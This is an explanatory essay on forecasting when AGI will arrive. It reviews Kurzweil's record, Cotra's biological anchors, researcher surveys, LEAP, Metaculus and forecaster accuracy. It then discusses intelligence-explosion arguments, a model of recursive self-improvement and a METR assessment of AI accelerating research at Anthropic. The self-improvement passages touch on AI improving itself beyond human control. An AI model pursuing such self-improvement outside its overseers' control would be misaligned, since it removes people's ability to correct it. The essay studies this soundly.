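Kurzweil often cites an accuracy rate of 86% for his predictions. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The 86% combines the first two groups, and the entirely correct predictions alone make up 78%.

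Kurzweil also counted as "essentially correct" predictions that he expected to come true a little late. He had predicted that a supercomputer would perform 20 million billion operations per second by 2009, and defended this by saying that IBM would have one running in 2012. He wrote that, by the same standard, his vision would be essentially correct if a computer passed the Turing test in 2033, although he would lose the bet with Kapor. In 2025 he told TWiT that the 86% were correct "within one year", a stricter standard than he had used in 2010.

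Some of his grades were generous. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be built into clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct, citing music players worn on sleeves and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. The number of predictions depends on how one divides up the text. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reproduces another of his assessments of the same book, in which he counts 108 predictions and rates 102 of them (94%) correct or essentially correct.

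Outside assessors rated the predictions much less favourably. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong, who had also studied the record of AI forecasts, divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest. A separate group put these figures at 30% and 57%. Armstrong called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Volunteers later judged Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 similarly, rating about half of them plainly false.

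These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. One volunteer mentioned a false prediction, that drivers would use "intelligent roads" for long journeys, and a true one, that local roads would remain conventional. Almost anyone could have made the second prediction. Many predictions also depend on the same trend, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

Most of the predictions concern gadgets and provide little evidence about AGI, but some are more relevant. In the 1980s Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. In 2001 he expected computers to read and model text on their own by the 2010s, which was roughly right. In 2020 a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that Kurzweil's forecasts about software had been more accurate than those about hardware and biology, which is surprising because he reasons from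 hardware.

### Hardware is not software

Kurzweil has always accepted that enough hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he concedes that the arrival of the software is more controversial than that of the hardware. Hardware alone did prove insufficient, since supercomputers reached his estimate of the brain's computing power in about 2012, when no program was close to general intelligence.

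In 2001 and 2005, Kurzweil's main answer to the question of where the software would come from was that researchers would copy the brain's design. The resolution of brain scans and the amount of brain data were doubling about every year, and he expected working models to follow. AI Impacts objects that he never used these trends to estimate how many years this would take, so his argument does not show that the software would be ready in time for the hardware.

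AI instead progressed through training large neural networks on text, a method Kurzweil had also mentioned in 2001. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he recalls the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt telling him in 1964 that adding layers would overcome the limits of early networks. Rosenblatt never tested this, and networks with many layers needed more computing power and data than anyone could afford. Between 1969 and 2016, the computing power a dollar buys rose about 2.8 billionfold, and such networks became practical.

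This history supports a weaker version of Kurzweil's fourth step: cheap computing lets researchers discover methods they could not have tested before. It does not show that the discoveries come when hardware matches a brain, and a machine with that much computing power may do nothing intelligent. A language model that needs 200 billion steps for each piece of a word, and writes 50 pieces a second, performs 10¹³ steps per second. This is 2,000 times fewer than Kurzweil's figure for the brain, so a machine can converse fluently with far less computing power than he estimated the brain to have.

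### Exponential trends end

Critics expect the exponential growth of computing power to end, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat when they run out of food. Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. But he argues that when one technology nears its limit, engineers have a strong incentive to develop the next, so the overall trend continues. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to continue the growth.

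Computing power kept growing through four earlier changes of technology, which gives this reply some support but does not guarantee that growth will continue through a fifth. Nanotubes did not replace silicon, yet growth continued, though at a slower rate than in 2001. The 2029 forecast requires the trend to last only a few more years, while the 2045 forecast requires it to continue, and to accelerate, for almost two more decades.

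### The complexity of the brain

In 2010 the biologist PZ Myers attacked Kurzweil's claim that the human genome gives a measure of how complex the brain's design is. Kurzweil had calculated that the compressed genome contains about 50 million bytes of information, about half of it concerning the brain. Myers replied that a brain develops through interactions among proteins, cells and their surroundings, which nobody can work out from the DNA sequence alone. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to derive the brain from its genome, only to put a limit on the amount of information in its initial design.

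A year later Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that brain science faces a "complexity brake". The more researchers learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to progress further, so understanding does not grow exponentially even if the data do. Kurzweil replied that the brain repeats the same patterns many times, so its design is much simpler than its number of connections suggests.

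The critics were probably right about brain science, but this hardly affects the 2029 forecast any more, because developers built language models without understanding the brain. Their criticism matters much more for the 2045 forecast, because connecting living brains to computers to make people a million times more intelligent requires detailed knowledge of how brains work. Better language models might help researchers acquire that knowledge, but they do not automatically supply it.

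### Choosing the evidence afterwards

Kurzweil presents computing as part of a much longer acceleration, from the first cells through the human species to the World Wide Web, with ever shorter gaps between major events. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* objects that he picked examples that fit this pattern. People also remember recent events in more detail, so almost any list of milestones drawn up today will have few from a billion years ago and many from the last century. The gaps will therefore appear to shrink whether or not progress is accelerating.

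The objection is weaker against the graph of computing prices, because speed and cost are measurable. But Kurzweil limits the law to "information technologies" and excludes, for example, the number of blades on a razor. Unless he can say in advance what counts as an information technology, he can drop any trend that isn't exponential. The singularity is hard to test for a similar reason. The New Republic's *The Prophet* calls it "somewhat hard to pin down by design".

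Since 2001 Kurzweil has also changed his figures for the brain, the rate of growth and the expected gain in intelligence, sometimes by large factors, but has kept his dates of 2029 and 2045. This suggests that the calculations support the dates less directly than he implies. The 2029 forecast may still be reasonable, since he made it when many experts thought AGI was a century away, and it now agrees with the forecast of Hassabis, who knows what Google DeepMind's unreleased systems can do.

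### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that used a more explicit version of the same method. She asked when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Whereas Kurzweil had compared the brain with the computing needed to run a machine, Cotra focused on the much larger amount needed to train one.

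Starting from an estimate of about 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain, she used several biological comparisons, which she called anchors. One anchor is the computing a brain does while a person grows up. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the total is 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations. Another is all the computing done by animal nervous systems over evolution, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations. Most of the others lay in between, and several extrapolated from smaller networks to estimate how much training a network as powerful as the brain would need. She gave each anchor a probability, then projected hardware prices, algorithmic improvements and budgets. Her median forecast was about 2050.

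The lowest and highest of these anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, or about 56 doublings, so the forecast depends heavily on the probabilities Cotra assigned to them. She stated those probabilities, so readers could replace them with their own, which is harder to do with Kurzweil's argument. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. The lowest anchor already looks too low as a threshold, because GPT-4 did not transform the economy. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, twenty times that anchor.

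In 2022 Cotra brought her median forward to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough for the transformation. By November 2026 she was basing her reasoning on the measured speed of that research instead of comparisons with the brain. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the present acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. She presents this as the result of a simple assumption, not as her own median forecast.

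## Surveys of researchers and panels of forecasters

Famous individual forecasts are a biased sample, because journalists and later writers choose which ones to repeat. Surveys reduce this bias because their organizers choose whom to ask before anyone answers. But the result still depends on who replies, how the question is worded and how the answers are combined.

### From many answers to one curve

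A single date does not show how sure the forecaster is, so surveys on AGI usually ask for several. In the largest survey of AI researchers, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, combined the answers in three steps:

1. Each researcher gave three pairs of a probability and a year, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080.
2. A smooth curve fitted to the three points gave that researcher's probability for every other year.
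3. Averaging all the curves, year by year, produced one curve for the whole group. The headline date is the year in which this curve reaches 50%.

The headline date from a survey may not match any respondent's view. If one researcher gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2047 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%. Two researchers who are both unsure and each answer 50% would produce the same average. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the LEAP surveys to individual experts' uncertainty and half to disagreement among experts.

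Grace and colleagues' method also cannot represent a researcher's view that AGI may never arrive, because it fits gamma distributions, a type of curve that always approaches a probability of 100%.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They invited 549 people and received 170 replies. The median answers were 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. About 65% of those invited from AGI conferences replied, but only 10% of those from a Greek AI association, so the sample probably contained too many people who already took AGI seriously. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 29 replied, and their median date for a 50% chance was 2050.

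Grace and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by writing to everyone who had recently published at leading AI conferences. In summer 2022 they contacted researchers who had published at two conferences, and 738 took part, a response rate of 17%. In October 2023 they covered six publications and conferences, and 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%. They paid participants and revealed little about the subject beforehand. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. This is some evidence that the sample was not full of enthusiasts, but it also means that few of the forecasts came from people who had studied the question.

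The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes physical tasks, so it is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI. Participants were to ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, not what people would adopt.

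In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had been 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved 13 years closer in about 14 months, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The additional conferences do not explain the change, because researchers from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the whole group. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the change suggests that many researchers had not foreseen how well language models would work.

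These researchers did not expect superintelligence to follow quickly after high-level machine intelligence. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of that milestone, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

### Tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues also asked 774 participants in 2023 when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The date for a 50% chance of this was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. In the 2022 survey, it was 2164.

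The two dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Yet it was more than 60 years later in all three surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that the date is later because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the question explicitly asked about feasibility, not adoption. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that respondents may have imagined people still working in a few jobs, such as the priesthood. The instructions should have excluded those jobs too, though respondents may not have followed them.

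The gap may also come from the questions asked before the main one. People who forecast full automation had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have made automating "every occupation" seem harder to them than automating "every task" seemed to people who had read only that phrase. Grace and colleagues do not know whether this caused the gap, because the two sets of questions also differed in other ways.

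A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the participants estimated the year for a given probability, while the other half estimated the probability for a given year. In 2023, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away under the first format and 34 years away under the second. Framing can matter even more when the probabilities are small. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of unlikely events.

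Because of these effects, 2047 is only a rough estimate. The 13-year shift is more trustworthy than the date because Grace and colleagues used the same mix of formats in both years, so any bias should have affected both results similarly.

They also estimated the remaining time indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, then projecting that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from asking directly about tasks and far below the 93 years from asking about occupations.

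### The AAAI survey

People often cite a 2025 survey as evidence that experts think AGI is far away. The survey accompanied a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), one of the field's main professional bodies. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the 475 respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies. The best-known result is that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

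This question was about method, not timing, so a respondent could expect AGI by 2030 through a new idea, or think that current methods would suffice but take 60 years. It also did not single out language models, although The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents the result as if it did. On a separate question about aims, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

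The forecast will be hard to score. According to The Decoder, the report's researchers thought AI systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked a human-like memory for events. AI agents have since become much better at long tasks, partly through more training in reasoning and partly through software that stores notes and manages the model's work. The sceptics' case looks weaker if these changes count as extensions of current approaches, but if they count as new ideas, the sceptics were arguably right to ask for more than scale.

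### The LEAP panel

LEAP, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys the same people repeatedly. Its panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from AI companies, along with about 60 superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. A separate group represents the American public.

In the eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast when AI would match highly skilled professionals in every office occupation at a limited cost. Forecasting Research reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does happen, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

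Headlines that say "experts expect AGI by 2050" leave out the condition. Multiplying the two answers gives a chance of about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050, and about 20% by 2039. The overall chance passes 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, that happens around 2057. (These figures are approximate, since they combine medians from two separate answers.)

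LEAP follows the same people over time, so a change in its results cannot come from a change in who replied. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale that places credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's ratings changed little, and 11% of people lowered theirs by more than a point.

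The panel's median expert expected the longest time horizon for AI agents at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May 2026, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result for Claude Mythos Preview that was already above the public's forecast and within 20 minutes of the experts'. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, while superforecasters expected it by 2028 and the public by 2037.

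The panel gave its AGI dates before OpenAI's model settled a Millennium Prize Problem in September and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Its next two surveys were about other matters. The Forecasting Research Institute covers the ninth in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and the tenth in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. It is hard to guess how far the proofs would move the panel's dates.

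### A disputed LEAP question

The institute partly accepted criticism of one question in the first survey. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and experts estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at that date. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

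*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, argues that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who is almost certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, and so answer 23%. Another who sees a 23% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel will recognise it could give the same answer. The answers do not distinguish these two views, so the institute changed its wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

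Critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. In it, AI could do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could make coffee in some homes. Respondents who expected less had no scenario that matched their view. One of the survey's authors replied that respondents only had to pick the closest match, so "slow" also covered slower progress. This is a fair reading of the instructions, but the label may still have influenced what respondents regarded as normal progress.

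The AGI question from 2026 avoids the first problem, since it asks directly for a probability.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can enter a forecast and change it at any time. Its two AGI questions define AGI by a checklist of tests instead of a general description.

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets the lower standard. A single system must pass a typed Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam given images of the pages, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It must have had very little training on past exams. A model trained on much of the internet may have seen many of them, so the question could stay open for reasons that have little to do with ability.

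The second question is about "general AI". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a betting site, lists four requirements:

- **Conversation:** the system reliably passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions designed to expose it.
- **Robotics:** given instructions and suitable hardware, it assembles a model car equivalent to a 1:8 scale kit of a Ferrari 312 T4.
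- **Knowledge:** it answers at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a large multiple-choice exam, and 90% on average.
- **Programming:** it solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.

A single system has to do all of this and be able, for example, to explain its answers or report on its progress with the car. A confident and credible statement by its developers that it meets the criteria settles the question, even without a demonstration.

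80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict because a system that did all office work but could not build the car would fail. It also considers the definition too lax because none of the tests involves long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

In mid-2026 the median date on Metaculus was September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI, the stronger standard. The middle half of the forecast for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036. On a separate question, forecasters put the first superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. They expect a much faster transition than the researchers in the 2023 survey, even though the 28 months start from a lower level of ability.

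These medians have moved both later and earlier. The median date in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in early 2025, June 2033 by late October, and 2030 again by mid-2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found the same pattern among prominent individual forecasters. Most of those it tracked moved their dates later during 2025, and all who changed their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

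### The forecasts side by side

The table also includes a survey by the website AI Digest, which recruited 421 people through social media and its newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

| Group | What they forecast | When they answered | Year with a 50% chance |
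|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's four groups | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2012–13 | 2040 |
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | Summer 2022 | 2060 |
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | October 2023 | 2047 |
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | October 2023 | 2116 |
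| AI Digest respondents, Epoch AI | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | Around the start of 2025 | 2030 |
| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research | Highly skilled professional work in every office occupation, at limited cost | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, Forecasting Research | Highly skilled professional work in every office occupation, at limited cost | April–May 2026 | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
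| Metaculus users | Weakly general AI: four tests, all on a computer | Mid-2026 | 2027 |
| Metaculus users | General AI: four harder tests, including robotics | Mid-2026 | 2030 |

AI Digest's respondents and the researchers in the 2023 survey used the same definition, but their forecasts are 17 years apart. AI progress between the two surveys may explain part of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from who took part, since people who subscribe to a newsletter about rapid AI progress are likely to expect it.

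The 20-year gap between LEAP's experts and Metaculus is harder to interpret because their definitions differ so much. One person could, without contradiction, expect a system that builds the model car and passes the exams to arrive in 2030 and one that outperforms top accountants, lawyers and architects decades later.

### How accurate the groups have been

None of the forecast dates for high-level AI has been reached, so researchers judge forecasters by their answers to shorter-term questions. The best evidence comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025.

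Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

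An event with a 2.3% chance does sometimes happen, and these four outcomes are not independent, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them. But the errors were all in the same direction.

AI researchers had made similar mistakes. 80,000 Hours notes that those surveyed in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027, although it could do so by 2024 at the latest. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem, but AI had done both mathematical tasks by 2026. LEAP's experts also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2025 their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and a quarter of them put it at 30% or less, but AI did so about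 a year later.

Forecasters have also been too optimistic. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported in 2023 that Metaculus users expected weakly general AI in January 2026. That month passed with the question still open. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about 18 tasks in both 2016 and 2023. The forecast dates moved later for 15 of them, which suggests that some of the 2016 forecasts were too early.

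Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Respondents to AI Digest's survey predicted how AI would perform on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was almost exactly right for machine-learning problems and very hard mathematics. It was too high for programming (88% against an actual 80.9%) and too low for simple computer use (60% against 72.6%) and cybersecurity (62% against 82%). They did worse on effects outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

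Epoch AI found that respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate on these questions as those who expected it later, so accuracy here does not show whose AGI date to trust. Forecasters can predict benchmark scores well and still disagree about what a high score implies for real work.

The general move towards earlier dates appears across several methods, but these are not fully independent. Researchers, superforecasters and Metaculus users all saw ChatGPT, and many of them read one another's forecasts, so they may be making the same mistake. This weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that the move is stronger evidence because it appears across independent methods.

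### What expertise in AI adds

On the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, both groups considered the actual outcomes unlikely on average, with experts giving them a probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. Over all the resolved questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, experts working in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Individual members of both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is a reason to prefer a group's forecast to any famous person's. There is no good evidence that the median beat the simple rule either.

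Forecasts seem to depend little on the type of expertise. In LEAP's first three surveys, 7.8% of comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists showed statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where they disagreed, they usually expected less progress.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. This is a point in favour of people who can see unreleased models. However, a group that always predicts fast progress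 will look best in any period when progress is fast, so 18 months of results cannot show whether the leaders have better judgement or just always expect fast progress.

AI systems now compete with human forecasters. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (Good Judgment, 2026) describes a LEAP survey from early 2026 that asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions. Superforecasters expected this by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033. By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on conventional questions. Researchers do not yet know how far that skill extends to less conventional questions, such as when AGI will arrive.

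## Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development

Most forecasts of AGI extrapolate from past progress. If AI systems take over the research that improves AI, progress could accelerate and AGI could arrive earlier than forecast. In 1965 Good called this an "intelligence explosion". For about sixty years the case for expecting one was almost entirely theoretical. In November 2026 METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, published an assessment based on data from inside a leading AI company.

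### Good's argument

Good's ultraintelligent machine would outdo people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

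Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because each improvement may be smaller than the last. If each machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as capable as the original. If the first gain is 10% but each later gain is half the previous one, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Good's premises establish only that every machine designs a better one, which is true in both cases.

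Good also compared the machine with individual people, although thousands of researchers build AI together. Chollet made this objection in a 2017 essay, pointing out that no single human brain has designed anything more intelligent than itself. A machine slightly better than the best researcher might therefore add little to what a whole field already does. But a company with such a machine could run as many copies as its computer chips allowed, so the objection matters less when more computing power is available.

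### Chalmers's premises

In 2010 Chalmers set out a more careful version in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any person, superintelligence will follow soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be superintelligence before too long.

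Every step assumes that no disaster, decision to stop or anything else intervenes. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so the argument does not require a sudden jump.

He supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a physical system that a computer could in principle imitate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The argument concerns only what machines can do, so Searle could accept it. Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus would reject the first premise.

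Going from human-level AI to something better requires an "extendible" method, one that its users can improve. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot produce a far more intelligent child by trying harder. An exact copy of a brain might be similarly hard to improve, except by running it faster. Developers of language models can improve them with more data, more computing power and better training methods, so their approach looks extendible.

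The step to superintelligence assumes that more intelligent systems are correspondingly better at designing intelligent systems. This assumption would fail if each gain were half the size of the previous one. Chalmers also considered whether machines might get better at designing AI without getting better at much else. This is a realistic concern because today's systems are much better at some tasks than others, and a system could be excellent at AI research but poor at negotiating a contract.

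Chalmers thought the main obstacles were likely to be "obstacles of motivation" rather than capacity, since people might choose not to build such systems or might prevent others from building them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down. He has since proposed a legal limit on how fast AI may improve itself.

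### A model of the feedback

Whether AI progress accelerates depends on how quickly improvements make further improvements easier, compared with how quickly the easy ideas run out. A simple model expresses this as a number, r, which is how many times software quality doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Software quality doubles when developers can get the same result with half the computing power.

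Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that software twice as good does twice as much research per month. The length of each doubling then follows in three steps:

1. One doubling of software quality requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last.
2. The AI systems now work twice as fast.
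3. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last.

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
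|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 75 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. When r is 2, the doublings take less than 12 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months, in total, however many there are. Taken literally, the model implies that software would become infinitely good in less than four years. Since that is impossible, the model must break down at some point, but it can't be used to predict when.

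The model leaves out several things that would slow progress. At r = 2 the ninth doubling takes about three weeks, which is less than the time developers now need for one large training run. The value of r may also fall as researchers use up the best ideas. The model also leaves out ways that better AI could speed progress, such as helping to design better chips and earning money to buy more of them.

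### Computing power for experiments

The most important omission is the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. An AI company has a limited number of chips for experiments. If its researchers suddenly worked ten times as fast, they could design ten times as many experiments but could not run them all. The extra work would still have some value, because they could choose experiments more wisely, find errors before a run started and test ideas on smaller models.

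One way to include this limit is to assume that research effort depends equally on labour and computing power, so that it is proportional to the square root of labour × computing power. With a fixed number of chips, doubling the labour multiplies effort by only √2, or about 1.41, and each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. At r = 2 this factor is 1, so the explosion that would have finished in 41 months becomes steady progress at one doubling a year. Progress accelerates only if r is above 2.

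A stricter form of the limit caps the speed-up. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to finish, even infinitely fast researchers could at most halve its length. Nobody knows which form of the limit fits AI research best, partly because no company has had enough AI labour to find out.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own research and development (R&D). According to a summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark results, training computing power, staff numbers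 and the use of AI. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and answers that someone can check. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or near 3 times.

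The public calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025 the company's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or that Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than its competitors did. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy to distinguish the best models from one another, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

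The scores of internal models make it much harder to argue that AI progress made a single jump, with the release of Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reach that conclusion.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A faster pace is not by itself evidence that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures around 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models. A new training method invented by people could produce such a speed-up. Epoch AI also warned that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

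METR confidently ruled out one alternative explanation, that Anthropic's training computing power had started growing faster. Its staff guess that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though they think other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. They also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this might soon change.

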